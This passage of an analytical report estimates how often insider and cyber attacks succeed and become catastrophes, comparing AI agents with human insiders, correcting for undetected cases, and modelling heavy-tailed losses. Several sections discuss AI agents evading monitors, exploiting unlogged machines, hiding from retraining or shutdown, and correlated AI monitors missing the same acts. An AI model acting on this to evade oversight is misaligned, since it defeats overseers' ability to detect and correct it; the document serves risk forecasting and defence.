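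According to the Nautilus Institute's *Scenarios of Insider Threats to Japan's Nuclear Facilities and Materials*, nearly all the stolen weapons-usable nuclear material that authorities have seized appears to have come from plants that handle it in bulk, as powder or liquid, where an insider can more easily remove a little at a time. An insider who splits one large theft into many small ones gets more attempts, each less likely to be noticed.

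Bunn and Sagan give complete counts of attempts to defeat single safeguards, which the case collections lack. A security expert from the Livermore weapons laboratory carried a radioactive sample through an exit detector five times, and the detector missed it three times, although its makers had been confident that it would work. In another study, researchers tested 120 types of tamper-indicating seal and defeated all of them, in about five minutes on average, with materials from a hardware store. These are success rates of 60% and 100%, but each covers one step by a skilled tester who had no reason to fear arrest. A thief would have to get past several safeguards, and with an independent 60% chance of passing each of three, the chance of passing all three would be 22%.

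### How an AI agent differs from an employee

Vetting, the fear of prison, the fact that a person has only one career, and personal grievance all shape the record of human insiders. An AI agent lacks most of them, at least in their human form. Some of these differences would raise its success rate and others would lower it.

Vetting mainly reduces the number of attempts, by keeping some would-be spies away from secrets. It is far from reliable. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, passed lie detector tests, and Smirnov was trusted until he stole. Pistillo and colleagues point out that many insider rules apply to "a person", so an AI model may get no equivalent check, and they suggest that models could therefore pose a higher risk than people. However, a developer can test a model with the same temptation thousands of times, which no employer can do with a recruit. This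 helps only to the extent that the model behaves in the test as it would at work. If weak vetting lets in many clumsy agents, the success rate per attempt should fall while the number of successes rises. Something similar happened among American spies in the 1980s, when the influx of amateurs lowered the success rate from 91% to 61%.

Fear of prison has a similar effect. In a hypothetical group of 100 employees who would like to steal, it deters 90. The ten who go ahead have found unusually good opportunities, and seven succeed, a success rate of 70%. If 100 AI agents held the same jobs and nothing deterred them, all 100 would try. Ten would have the same good opportunities, and seven of those would succeed. If the other 90 succeeded 20% of the time, they would add 18 successes. The success rate would fall to 25%, but the number of successes would rise from seven to 25. A forecaster who used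 the human rate of 70% would expect far too few failures, and hence too few warnings. The human rate may be more accurate for a model that does try to avoid discovery, perhaps because its developer would retrain it or shut it down.

An employee who gets caught seldom gets another chance with the same employer. Employers dismissed 68% of the fraudsters in ACFE's cases. When an AI agent fails, the next run may start an hour later with the same access, unless someone has noticed and revoked that access. If each attempt had a 20% chance of success, an agent would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. But defenders can stop every copy of a model at once by withdrawing it, whereas dismissing one employee doesn't stop any others.

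A long career also gives a human insider time to learn the organisation's weaknesses and rise to a position of trust. The median loss was $50,000 when the fraudster had worked there for less than a year and $200,000 after more than ten years. Owners and executives took more than nine times as much as ordinary employees. Only 11% of the frauds involved no concealment. An AI agent that loses its memory after each run would struggle to keep false accounts consistent for 12 months, which lowers its success rate in slow schemes. It has an advantage in quick schemes, because it may receive an executive's level of access on its first day and finish long before a colleague grows suspicious.

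Only a minority of insiders appear to act out of grievance. The Software Engineering Institute's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2019), which analysed the CERT collection, found signs of disgruntlement in only 4.6% of insiders, though two thirds of those committed sabotage. Among spies who began after 1990, disgruntlement made up 15% of recorded motives, compared with 28% for money and 22% for loyalty to another country or cause. But human motives of all kinds tend to leave traces. Dismissal was a source of stress in 375 of the CERT incidents and resignation in 245, so an employer knows when to be careful and can cut off access on the day somebody leaves. An AI agent has no debts, exit interview or last day at work to warn an employer.

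ACFE found at least one behavioural warning sign in 84% of fraudsters. Bunn and Sagan cite a study in which 97% of computer saboteurs had worried a colleague or supervisor beforehand, but their organisations had ignored the signs. Both figures come from looking back at guilty people, and without knowing how many innocent employees behave the same way, we cannot tell how well these signs predict an attack. Employee fraud still comes to light mainly because colleagues notice things. If an AI agent gives them less to notice, more of its attempts will succeed, and the successful ones will last longer.

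The obvious substitute for the lost tips is a log of every command an agent runs. An employer could never keep such a complete record of a human fraudster's conversations and paperwork. Logs can only make up for the missing tips if people read them and act on them. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats* attributes most failures to prevent or detect insider incidents to human behaviour rather than technology, and the same people would be supervising the AI agents.

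## Successes that are found late or never

A success rate calculated from records is accurate only if the records include the same share of successes as of failures, and they rarely do. Spies who pass documents for years may never appear in a database, while email filters block millions of messages that no investigator counts. Forecasters who know what share of each is missing can correct the rate with simple arithmetic, but finding those shares is much harder, especially for successes that nobody has discovered.

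### Correcting for missing cases

The detection probability of an attempt is the chance that anyone ever notices and records it. Let dS be this probability for successes and dF for failures, and let s and f be the numbers of recorded successes and failures. If S successes really happened, people recorded about S × dS of them, so S is about s/dS. By the same reasoning, the true number of failures is about f/dF. The true success rate, in a form equivalent to the earlier odds formula for American spies, is then:

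p = (s/dS) / (s/dS + f/dF)

Suppose a company has records of 10 successful attacks and 90 failed ones, which looks like a success rate of 10%. The true rate could be much higher or lower:

| Share of successes recorded | Share of failures recorded | True successes | True failures | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| 33% | 90% | 30 | 100 | 23% |
| 33% | 9% | 30 | 1,000 | 3% |

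Only the ratio of the two detection probabilities affects the estimated success rate. If people recorded 1% of successes and 1% of failures, the estimate would still be the correct 10%, even though 9,900 of the 10,000 attempts would be missing. Verizon's breach data are an extreme version of the last row, because they leave out nearly all failures.

The number of warnings per success depends only on how many successes are missing from the records. In both of the last two rows, people noticed 90 failures and 30 successes took place, so they had three warnings per success, rather than the nine calculated from the raw records. The other 910 failures in the last row went unnoticed, so they don't affect this ratio.

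The correction is least reliable when few successes have been recorded, as is usually the case with a new danger. If none have been recorded, the formula gives a success rate of zero whatever the value of dS. But if people notice only a third of successes, they would miss all of five successes 13% of the time.

### How long intruders stay hidden

Some successful intrusions are missing from the data only because they have not been discovered yet. Dwell time, the time between an intruder's entry and its discovery, had a median of 14 days in Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), up from 11 the year before. The report covers intrusions that the Google-owned security firm investigated in 2025. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who had taken IT jobs at the victim organisation. Intrusions that used BRICKSTORM, a program that gives spies a hidden way back into a network,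 went undiscovered for 393 days on average.

Victims often learn of an intrusion from somebody else. In 52% of Mandiant's cases the organisation found the first evidence itself, up from 43% in 2024. An outside party told the organisation in 34% of cases, and the attackers did in 14%. In ransomware cases the attackers' share was 44%, since criminals who want a ransom have to contact the victim. The probability that a successful attack is detected therefore depends on the attacker's goal. It is close to 100% for an attacker who locks a company's files and demands money, and may be very low for one who quietly copies them.

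IBM's annual study of breach costs found much longer delays. The latest edition covers 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026 (IBM, 2026). SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) says victims took an average of 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it. The total of 247 days was 2.5% longer than a year earlier. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) calls this the first increase after five years of improvement.

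The 14-day and 183-day figures differ partly because Mandiant reports a median and IBM a mean. A few very long cases can greatly raise a mean without moving the median. Xu and Nguyen (2022), in *Statistical Modeling of Data Breach Risks*, collected 2,123 breach reports that organisations filed in California between 2012 and 2020. Among the reports that gave both dates, the median time from breach to identification was 20 days and the mean was 102. Victims identified 18% of the breaches on the day they happened, but one went unidentified for 3,140 days, or more than eight years.

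If the mean were five times the median, Mandiant's median of 14 days would correspond to a mean of about 70, so skew alone doesn't explain IBM's figure. The samples also differ. Mandiant dates intrusions through its own investigations, and IBM's figures come from interviews with victims.

Both studies omit intrusions that nobody ever found, so the true delays must be longer. If a third of all intrusions are never found, the median delay for all intrusions equals the 75th percentile among those that are found. With delays as skewed as these, that could be several times the published median. In Xu and Nguyen's data, the median would rise from 20 days to 96.

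### Why recent periods look safer

Any count of recent successes is incomplete because breaches take time to discover and then to disclose. The median organisation in Xu and Nguyen's data took 44 days to notify people after identifying a breach, and some took far longer. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) recounts that Uber suffered a breach of 57 million identities in October 2016, but the public did not learn of it until November 2017.

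Insurers have long had the same problem with accidents that have happened but that customers have not yet reported. They correct for it with a table called a run-off triangle. Each row covers the incidents of one period, and each column shows how many of them people had reported after a given time. Here is a made-up example for breaches in one year, as it would look at the end of December:

| Breaches that happened in | Reported by end of same quarter | One quarter later | Two quarters later | Three quarters later | Estimated total |
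|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 20 | 50 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| April–June | 22 | 55 | 88 | | 110 |
| July–September | 24 | 60 | | | 120 |
| October–December | 26 | | | | 130 |

The first row shows that victims report only 20% of breaches in the quarter they happen, 50% by the end of the next quarter and 80% by the end of the one after that. The example assumes that they report all of them by the fourth quarter. Dividing the latest count for each quarter by the matching share gives the estimated total, which for October to December is 26 ÷ 0.20 = 130. This is the same correction as s/dS, with a detection probability that grows over time. The estimated totals show that breaches rose by 30% over the year, from 100 in the first quarter. Someone who read only the latest counts of 100, 88, 60 and 26 might wrongly conclude that security had improved dramatically.

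The same reversal has happened with real data. In *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency*, Avanzi, Tan and colleagues (2023) studied breaches that organisations had to report to the attorneys general of eight American states. The raw counts fell after 2020, but once the researchers added the breaches they expected organisations to report later, the counts rose in every state.

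This kind of correction goes wrong if reporting delays change and the analyst assumes they haven't. Avanzi and colleagues found that the share of breaches reported in the quarter they happened fell from over 30% in 2017 to under 15% in 2021. An analyst who still divided the reported count by 30% in 2021 would have estimated less than half the true number. Their model avoids this by letting the pattern of delays vary over time. Organisations also reported large breaches more slowly, with about 80% reported within a year compared with 90% of small ones, so the most harmful recent cases are the most likely to be missing.

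If failures are recorded quickly, as blocked logins usually are, late discovery lowers the measured success rate as well as the number of successes counted. Suppose 10 of 100 attempts in a quarter succeed. If people record all 90 failures at once but find only two of the successes by the end of the quarter, the measured rate is 2 in 92, or about 2%. It rises to 10% over the next year only because people find the other eight successes.

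A run-off triangle can't account for cases that nobody will ever report. Avanzi and colleagues call the share of breaches that organisations report the "reporting propensity", and it can be small. When Australia replaced voluntary reporting with a legal duty, notifications rose by 712% from the previous year. If the true number of breaches stayed about the same, the voluntary scheme had recorded at most 12% of them.

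### The fraud that Arthur Andersen's collapse exposed

Researchers need an event that suddenly exposes hidden successes to measure the share that people would otherwise never find. The fall of the American accounting firm Arthur Andersen was one such event. Andersen had audited Enron, the energy company whose false accounts came to light in late 2001, as well as about a fifth of large American public companies. These companies all had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to look for problems that Andersen had missed. Investors who bet on falling share prices also searched the companies for similar fraud, as did journalists.

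Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2014), in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, treated this as a natural experiment, meaning an event outside the researchers' control that divides people or companies into groups much as an experimenter would. In the final version of the study, they compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted only frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003, so the new scrutiny could not have deterred anyone from starting them.

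The share of companies caught in a fraud equals the share that commit one multiplied by the detection probability. If both groups committed fraud equally often, and the scrutiny exposed every fraud at the former Andersen clients, then:

normal detection probability = share of other companies caught ÷ share of former Andersen clients caught

If 3% of other companies and 9% of former Andersen clients were caught committing fraud, for instance, the detection probability would be one third. The actual result was close to this. Dyck said in the University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds* that three times as much fraud was detected at the former Andersen clients. The best estimate of the detection probability was 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%, which implies that the true amount of fraud was between 2.2 and 4.1 times the observed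 amount. The 2014 draft had estimated that one quarter of fraud was detected.

The estimates depend on the definition of fraud, ranging from 29% for frauds that auditors brought to light to 52% for cases in which the American financial regulator took action. The researchers based their 33% on auditor-detected frauds and corrected accounts, because a change of auditor was most likely to expose those. They use the word "fraud" loosely. Companies settled the securities cases out of court, so nobody proved intent, and some of the corrected accounts may have contained honest mistakes.

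The result's reliability depends mainly on two assumptions, one of which is that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies to begin with. If they had committed fraud 1.5 times as often, the true detection probability would be about 50% instead of 33%. The researchers checked eight measures of misconduct for 1998 to 2000 and found no sign that Andersen's clients were worse. When they repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, after the special scrutiny had faded, the difference between the groups disappeared.

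The assumption that the scrutiny exposed every fraud at the former Andersen clients is much less plausible. If it exposed only 80% of them, the normal detection probability was 0.33 × 0.8, or about 26%. Scrutiny of all companies also increased after Enron, which would have raised the number of frauds caught in the comparison group. Both errors make the estimate too high, so if the two groups were equally honest, one third is better treated as an upper limit than as a midpoint.

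The study gives a value of dS for one kind of success, misreporting by managers of large public companies, which have their accounts audited every year. It gives no value of dF, because a false figure that an accountant refused to accept would not appear in either group. A cautious forecaster could use one third as a starting value for other concealed schemes by insiders. That value has little bearing on ransomware, which victims discover through the ransom demand, or on espionage, which is not subject to an annual audit.

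### Estimating hidden cases from overlapping lists

Capture-recapture estimation needs no scandal, only two or more incomplete lists of the same kind of case. Biologists first used it to count fish. Binette and Steorts (2021), in *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, give the basic formula, in which n1 and n2 are the lengths of the two lists and m is the number of cases on both:

estimated total = n1 × n2 ÷ m

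Suppose a company's monitoring software has found 60 intrusions and outside researchers have found 40, of which 24 appear on both lists. The software caught 24 of the researchers' 40, or 60%. If it also caught 60% of all intrusions, there were 100 in total. The two lists together contain 76, so 24 are on neither list. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) reduces the problem to estimating the chance that a case appears on any list, which for successful attacks is dS.

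The formula works only if the lists are independent, meaning that a case's presence on one list doesn't change its chance of being on the other. Attacks are unlikely to meet this condition, because an intruder careful enough to evade one detector will usually be better at evading the next. For example, if each detector has an 80% chance of finding each of 100 clumsy intrusions and a 10% chance of finding each of 100 careful ones, each list will contain about 90 cases, and about 65 will appear on both. The formula then gives 90 × 90 ÷ 65, or about 125 intrusions, instead of the actual 200.

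If the careful intruders hide from every detector, the estimate leaves them out. Each list would contain 80 cases, with 64 appearing on both, for an estimated total of 100. Because the lists overlap so heavily, an analyst would conclude that the detectors were missing almost nothing. The analyst could not discover the mistake from the lists, since another hundred invisible intrusions would leave both unchanged.

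The method's best-known recent use shows how much an estimate can depend on this assumption. In 2013, British police, charities and other bodies had 2,744 potential victims of modern slavery on their lists. From the overlaps between the lists, the government estimated that there were 10,000 to 13,000 victims, which implies that the lists contained between 21% and 27% of them. Silverman, who had produced this estimate, re-examined it in *Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery* (2019) and found that a small proportion of the possible statistical models gave rather different answers.

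Adding more lists helps analysts allow for links between particular lists, but the estimate still depends on an assumption about the cases on no list, which no data can test. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) shows that two models can fit the observed cases equally well and still give totals that differ by any amount, because they make different assumptions about the unlisted cases. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues advise analysts not to produce an estimate if they can't justify such an assumption from what they know about the subject. That is often the right advice for attackers who actively try to stay hidden. The result of the formula can still be useful as a rough minimum if a case on one list is more likely than average to be on the other.

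### Logs that nobody reads

Even a complete log of an AI agent's commands reveals harm only if somebody reads it, so the detection probability of a harmful success is itself a chain:

dS = P(logged) × P(someone reads the log | logged) × P(reader recognises the harm | read)

If the log is complete, staff or monitoring software examine 5% of it, and they recognise 80% of the harmful acts they see, then dS is 4%. Failures may be easier to find than successes, which would make the recorded success rate too low. A refused command often produces an error message that software can search for, whereas a successful data theft may look like ordinary file copying.

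Logs have an advantage over records of human crime because investigators can go back and read a random sample of them. Suppose agents complete 100,000 runs and a monitor flags 40 harmful successes. Staff then read 2,000 of the other runs, chosen at random, and find three more. That suggests the monitor missed about 150 successes, so its detection probability was about 40 ÷ 190, or 21%. With only three cases, the estimate is imprecise, and the 95% interval for the number missed is about 30 to 440. But random selection gives every unflagged run the same chance of being read, however well the agent evaded the monitor, so the estimate doesn't depend on the independence assumption that undermines capture-recapture.

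Sampling still misses acts that the reader doesn't recognise as harmful and acts that aren't in the log. Human intruders already exploit gaps in logging. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes spies who establish themselves on routers and similar devices that ordinary security software doesn't monitor. Some intruders also delete logs. An agent that gained access to an unmonitored machine could disappear from every list. Two AI monitors built on the same model may also miss the same acts, in which case their close agreement would be falsely reassuring.

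Delay matters for AI agents as well, since developers have taken months to find some unauthorised acts. Organisations commonly keep logs for 90 days. In a BRICKSTORM intrusion of average length, the logs showing how the intruder got in had therefore expired about 300 days before anyone looked for them. Mandiant warns that victims without such evidence may have to assume and disclose the worst case. Missing logs can therefore lead victims to report successes that didn't happen, as well as hide real ones.

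### Attacks that end before anyone responds

Detection adds a case to the records and, if it comes early enough, stops the attack. A fast attack can succeed before anyone detects it, even if every attack is eventually recorded. As a rough illustration, suppose an intruder's chance of discovery is the same in every hour, and the median time to discovery is 14 days. An attack that needs 14 days has a 50% chance of being discovered before it ends, while an attack that needs one hour has a chance of about 0.2%.

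Mandiant reports that the median time between a break-in and the hand-off of access to a second criminal group, such as a ransomware gang, fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in, so the hand-off needs no negotiation. Mandiant attributes the change to closer cooperation rather than AI. The figure covers only one stage of an attack, but staff who leave a minor alert for a few hours may still be too late.

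IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) argues that AI can cut the time for an attack from weeks to hours, and that defences designed for human attackers increasingly can't keep up. IBM sells security products, and its breach figures don't measure how long AI-driven attacks took. But greater speed would clearly raise success rates, because human base rates count attacks that staff interrupted halfway as failures, and some of those would have succeeded if they had been faster.

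How much speed raises the success rate depends on how many attacks staff currently interrupt. Suppose that out of 100 human intruders, 20 get past the automatic defences and staff stop 10 of those before they finish, so the success rate is 10%. An AI agent that got past the automatic defences equally often, but finished before anyone responded, would succeed 20% of the time. If staff had stopped only one of the 20, speed would raise the rate from 19% to 20%. Speed does not help against a filter or a locked account, which works as quickly as the attacker. Defenders are also automating the later stages of defence. IBM reports that half of the breached organisations in its study had deployed AI agents to hunt for, respond to and contain threats.

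## How many successes become catastrophes

Most successful intrusions and thefts cause modest losses, and a few cause most of the damage. P(catastrophe | full success), the last factor in the chain from attempt to catastrophe, is therefore small, and forecasters have to estimate it from a few dozen cases. Public records suggest that between one in 6,000 and one in 20,000 reported cyber incidents has cost around a billion dollars. Researchers disagree about how quickly the odds fall for larger losses.

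### Why the average loss misleads

Nobody is ten times as tall as the median adult, so one unusual person barely changes the average height of a crowd. Cyber losses have a heavy tail, which means that extreme values are rare but large enough, and common enough, to dominate the total. In this made-up example, each tenfold rise in the loss makes an incident five times rarer:

| Loss per incident | Incidents | Total loss | Share of all losses |
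|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 3,125 | $31 million | 2% |
| $100,000 | 625 | $63 million | 3% |
| $1 million | 125 | $125 million | 6% |
| $10 million | 25 | $250 million | 13% |
| $100 million | 5 | $500 million | 25% |
| $1 billion | 1 | $1,000 million | 51% |

The median loss is $10,000, but the average is about $504,000. One incident out of 3,906 causes half the damage, and without it the average would be $248,000. More data wouldn't settle the average, because someone who collected five times as many incidents would expect to find one that cost $10 billion, which would double the average to about $1 million.

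The average keeps growing because each row has a fifth as many incidents as the row above, but each incident costs ten times as much, so the total loss doubles. Mathematicians describe such a distribution with a power law:

P(loss ≥ x) is proportional to x^(−b)

A tenfold rise in x divides the probability by 10^b. In the example, b is about 0.7, since 10^0.7 is about 5. If b is 1 or less, the distribution has an infinite mean, so the average of a growing sample never settles. Real losses can't be infinite, but an average from past cases may still be far too low.

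### What recorded losses look like

The most detailed public figures come from the Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), which draws on a database of more than 150,000 publicly known incidents. Between 2015 and 2024, the median loss was $603,000, the mean was $14 million, and 5% of losses exceeded $32 million. Companies with annual revenue above $10 billion had a median loss of $2.2 million, about six times that of companies with revenue below $100 million. The gap was wider at the 95th percentile, where losses were $266 million for the larger companies and $9 million for the smaller ones.

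Losses have also grown. In the study's trend analysis, the median loss rose from $190,000 in 2008 to $2.9 million in 2024, and the 90th percentile rose from $6.0 million to $28.5 million.

These figures probably overstate the typical loss, because small losses seldom become public through a lawsuit or stock market filing. Insurance claims give lower figures. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* measures what insurers paid or set aside, and SecurityInfoWatch's *Verizon Business study finds median breach costs have nearly doubled since 2019* puts the medians at about $38,000 for small and midsize businesses and $283,000 for large enterprises. But 2.5% of large enterprises' claims exceeded $22 million. Claims above $1 million made up 88% of the insurer AXA XL's cyber losses over a decade, according to FF News' *Large Loss Claims Account for 88% of All Its Global Cyber Losses*.

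*Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) uses an earlier list of 24 events over 30 years that each hit many organisations and cost at least $800 million. Dividing 24 by the 150,000 incidents in Cyentia's database gives a rough catastrophe rate of about one in 6,000. Six of the 24 happened in the last decade. Dividing six by ten years of incidents, at the public record's current growth of about 12,000 a year, gives one in 20,000.

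Both estimates are crude. The list includes accidents, such as the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed computers worldwide in 2024, and it leaves out disasters that hit a single company. The denominator leaves out incidents that never became public. If people record all catastrophes but only a third of ordinary successes, the true share of successes that become catastrophes is a third of the measured share. If 10% of attempts succeed, one catastrophe in 6,000 successes would mean one in 60,000 attempts.

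### How heavy is the tail?

Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, found that the number of personal identities lost per event followed a power law with b = 0.7 ± 0.1, whatever the type or size of the organisation. Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, found a less extreme tail in 2,253 American breaches made public between 2005 and 2015. They tested more than 20 distributions against the number of records exposed, and only the log-normal fitted. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve, is also heavy-tailed. But its mean is finite, unlike that of a power law with b = 0.7, and each further tenfold rise in size reduces the probability by a larger factor than the last.

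Edwards and colleagues also found that neither the size nor the frequency of breaches had grown over the decade. Because breach sizes are heavy-tailed, yearly totals can jump sharply by chance. In their simulations, which had no underlying trend, the total number of exposed records rose by at least 282% from one year to the next about 18% of the time.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Maillart and Sornette fitted only the tail, while Edwards and colleagues fitted the whole distribution and reported that the two tails were indistinguishable in the data. The choice matters when someone extrapolates. Suppose that 5% of losses exceed $32 million, as in Cyentia's data. One can then continue the curve either as a log-normal with Cyentia's median or as a power law with b = 0.7:

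| Loss of at least | Log-normal | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 in 940 | 1 in 220 |
| $100 billion | 1 in 3.1 million | 1 in 5,600 |

These odds are much too high for incidents in general, because they apply only to incidents with a published loss, which tend to be the costly ones. The columns are still useful for comparing the two curves, which differ by a factor of about four at $1 billion and by more than 500 at $100 billion.

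Later evidence leans towards the heavier tail. Edwards and colleagues' model gave a 16% chance of a malicious breach of 130 million records or more in the three years from September 2015. Before the end of 2016, Yahoo had disclosed one theft of at least 500 million accounts and another of more than a billion. The model's chance of a breach that large must have been well below 16%, though one surprise doesn't refute a model. For financial losses, *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites studies that put b between 0.6 and 0.7. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) found infinite-mean behaviour in most business sectors between 2008 and 2020.

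The result is somewhat weaker when losses are measured in dollars instead of records. In a cost formula that Edwards and colleagues quote, a breach's cost grows with the number of records to the power 0.76, so a tenfold larger breach costs about six times as much. A b of 0.7 for records becomes 0.7 ÷ 0.76, or 0.92, for dollars. Because the original estimate is uncertain, the value for dollars could be above or below 1.

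Henderson and colleagues used a language model to search insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 for events that hit several organisations at once. They found more than 150 and used the number of victims as a proxy for losses. Event sizes plausibly followed a power law, with each tenfold increase in size making an event five to seven times rarer (b between 0.70 and 0.85). They expect an event 100 times larger than the largest in their data about once every 206 years, with losses of $100 billion to $250 billion. That estimate extrapolates from only five years of claims. The number of victims is also a noisy proxy, since one of the four events with billion-dollar losses ranked only seventh by that measure.

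### NotPetya and the Binance theft

In June 2017, hackers from Russian military intelligence planted a destructive program, later named NotPetya, in an update to M.E.Doc, accounting software used by businesses across Ukraine. NotPetya copied itself from machine to machine without further instructions, using stolen passwords and flaws in Windows, and scrambled the data it found. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying could not restore the files.

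The program soon spread beyond Ukraine. According to Andy Greenberg's 2018 account in *Wired*, the Danish shipping company Maersk had M.E.Doc on a computer in its Odesa office and lost most of its worldwide network within hours. Maersk put its losses at up to $300 million, and the American drug maker Merck lost about $870 million. NotPetya even hit Rosneft, Russia's state oil company. The White House estimated the total damage at $10 billion. Maersk might have lost more, but a power cut in Ghana had disconnected a server there, preserving the only surviving copy of data it needed to rebuild its network.

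The program spread to Maersk, Merck and Rosneft without the attackers having to break into each one. The number of victims depended on how many networks were connected and had the same weaknesses, which the attackers couldn't control once they had released the program. A forecaster who estimated severity from the intended target would have been wrong by a wide margin.

The theft from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, was extreme but did not spread to other companies. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) summarises the exchange's own investigation. In June 2026 an engineer downloaded a malicious copy of a common programming tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the passwords, but the attackers had already learned what the engineer and his colleagues did. In September they invited a second engineer to a fake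 job interview and persuaded him to download a coding "assignment" containing malicious code onto his work computer. On 20 October they used that computer to reach an internal AI tool, then used the tool to reach the computers of the first engineer and a third engineer.

The last stage took hours. On 29 October the attackers used the first engineer's credentials to run a program inside the systems that handle Binance's wallets. BNN Bloomberg's *Gone in 20 minutes* (2026) reports that they took about $6.3 billion, most of it in around 20 minutes. Compromising the system that authorises transactions gave them access to many wallets at once. The FBI blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor.

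Binance said it had already stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026. If each counts as one attempt, there were 57 failures before the catastrophe and the success rate was 1 in 58, or 1.7%. A failure can help the attacker more than the defender. Binance responded correctly to the June intrusion, but the attackers still used what they had learned from it.

Earlier thefts would also have been a poor guide to the size of the Binance theft. According to Chainalysis figures cited in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026), suspected North Korean cryptocurrency thefts totaled more than $13 billion from 2021 through 2026. The Binance theft makes up nearly half of that. The same group's largest previous theft, from the exchange Bybit in 2025, was $1.4 billion.

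Both NotPetya and the Binance theft exceeded the $1 billion threshold that California and New York use, but the Binance losses were easier to reverse. Companies froze about $3 billion of the stolen money, and Binance had replaced 98% of the affected assets by 31 October, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026). A forecaster who requires lasting harm to the public might count NotPetya as a catastrophe and the Binance theft as a very large but ordinary loss.

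### Do small incidents predict large ones?

If catastrophes came in a fixed proportion to minor incidents, forecasters could estimate the number of catastrophes by counting minor incidents and dividing by the ratio. The idea goes back to Herbert Heinrich, an engineer at an American insurance company. In his 1931 book *Industrial Accident Prevention*, he estimated that out of 330 similar workplace accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a major injury. Safety managers drew these numbers as a triangle, and many concluded that preventing minor accidents would prevent major ones in proportion. Heinrich's case files have not survived, so nobody can check the numbers.

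Later accident records don't support a fixed ratio. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, non-fatal injuries and illnesses in private industry fell from 5.0 to 2.8 per 100 full-time workers between 2003 and 2018, a drop of 44%. Fatal injuries among all workers fell only from 4.0 to 3.5 per 100,000, about an eighth.

Serious accidents often have different causes from minor ones. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. An independent panel found that BP had mistaken its improving injury rate for evidence that it had the risk of fires and explosions under control. Suppose a factory has 990 cut hands a year and ten gas leaks, each with a 5% chance of causing an explosion. If new gloves prevent 900 of the cuts, the number of incidents falls by 90%, but the risk of an explosion stays the same.

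The ratio between extreme and ordinary cyber losses also changes over time. According to the Cyentia Institute's figures, the 90th-percentile loss from a system intrusion fell from 343 times the median in 2008 to less than six times the median in 2024, because the median doubled while the 90th percentile fell from $221 million to $7.4 million.

Edwards and colleagues, however, tested whether a different process generates the largest breaches and rejected the idea. The Xtreme edition of the Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2020) examined 103 extreme losses from 2015 to 2019 and traced most of them to familiar weaknesses and well-resourced attackers rather than freak events. Attackers often get in by ordinary means, as they did at Binance.

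The difference between a minor incident and a catastrophe is how much an intruder can reach after getting in. According to the Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2021), insiders or outside partners caused or contributed to 34 of the 50 largest incidents that affected several organisations. Those 34 account for 99% of the recorded losses. Minor incidents can therefore help forecasters estimate how often attackers get in, but estimating how many successes become catastrophes also requires knowing what each compromised account or machine can control.

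### What a clean record allows

An AI agent may have many small successes on record and no catastrophe. That record still sets an upper limit on the catastrophe rate. If each of n independent successes has probability p of becoming a catastrophe, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. After 1,000 successes without a catastrophe, the upper bound is 3 ÷ 1,000, or 0.3%, which allows one catastrophe in about 330 successes. Ruling out a rate of one in 6,000 would take about 18,000 successes without a catastrophe. If losses have a heavy tail, catastrophes could account for most of the expected damage even at a rate far below the bound. A 0.1% chance of a $10 billion loss adds $10 million to the expected cost of each success.

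The bound fails if attackers improve. Suppose that 950 of the 1,000 successes came from older agents, each with a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the last 50 came from a new model with a 2% chance each time. The probability of seeing no catastrophes is 0.9999^950 × 0.98^50, or about 33%. In that case, an analyst would set the upper limit at 0.3%, although the current rate was nearly seven times that. Using only the new model's 50 successes gives a bound of 6%, which does cover the true rate.

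The bound also fails if the cases are not comparable. A thousand thefts from small shops cannot show what would happen at an exchange that holds billions of dollars, because no shop had that much to lose. A thousand intrusions are also not a thousand independent trials if they came from 20 campaigns that each reused one method. If every intrusion in a campaign would have had the same outcome, n is 20 and the upper bound rises from 0.3% to about 14%.

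## Tests in which every attempt is counted

Test organisers know who attacked, how often, and how each attempt ended, so they don't have to guess how many failures went unrecorded. In 2025, mock attackers won 6% of simulated assaults on American nuclear sites. In late 2026, two of the newest AI models took over a simulated company network in every run that finished. These figures are exact for the tests but uncertain as forecasts, because many of the AI results come from about ten attempts at a single undefended target.

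### People who attack by agreement

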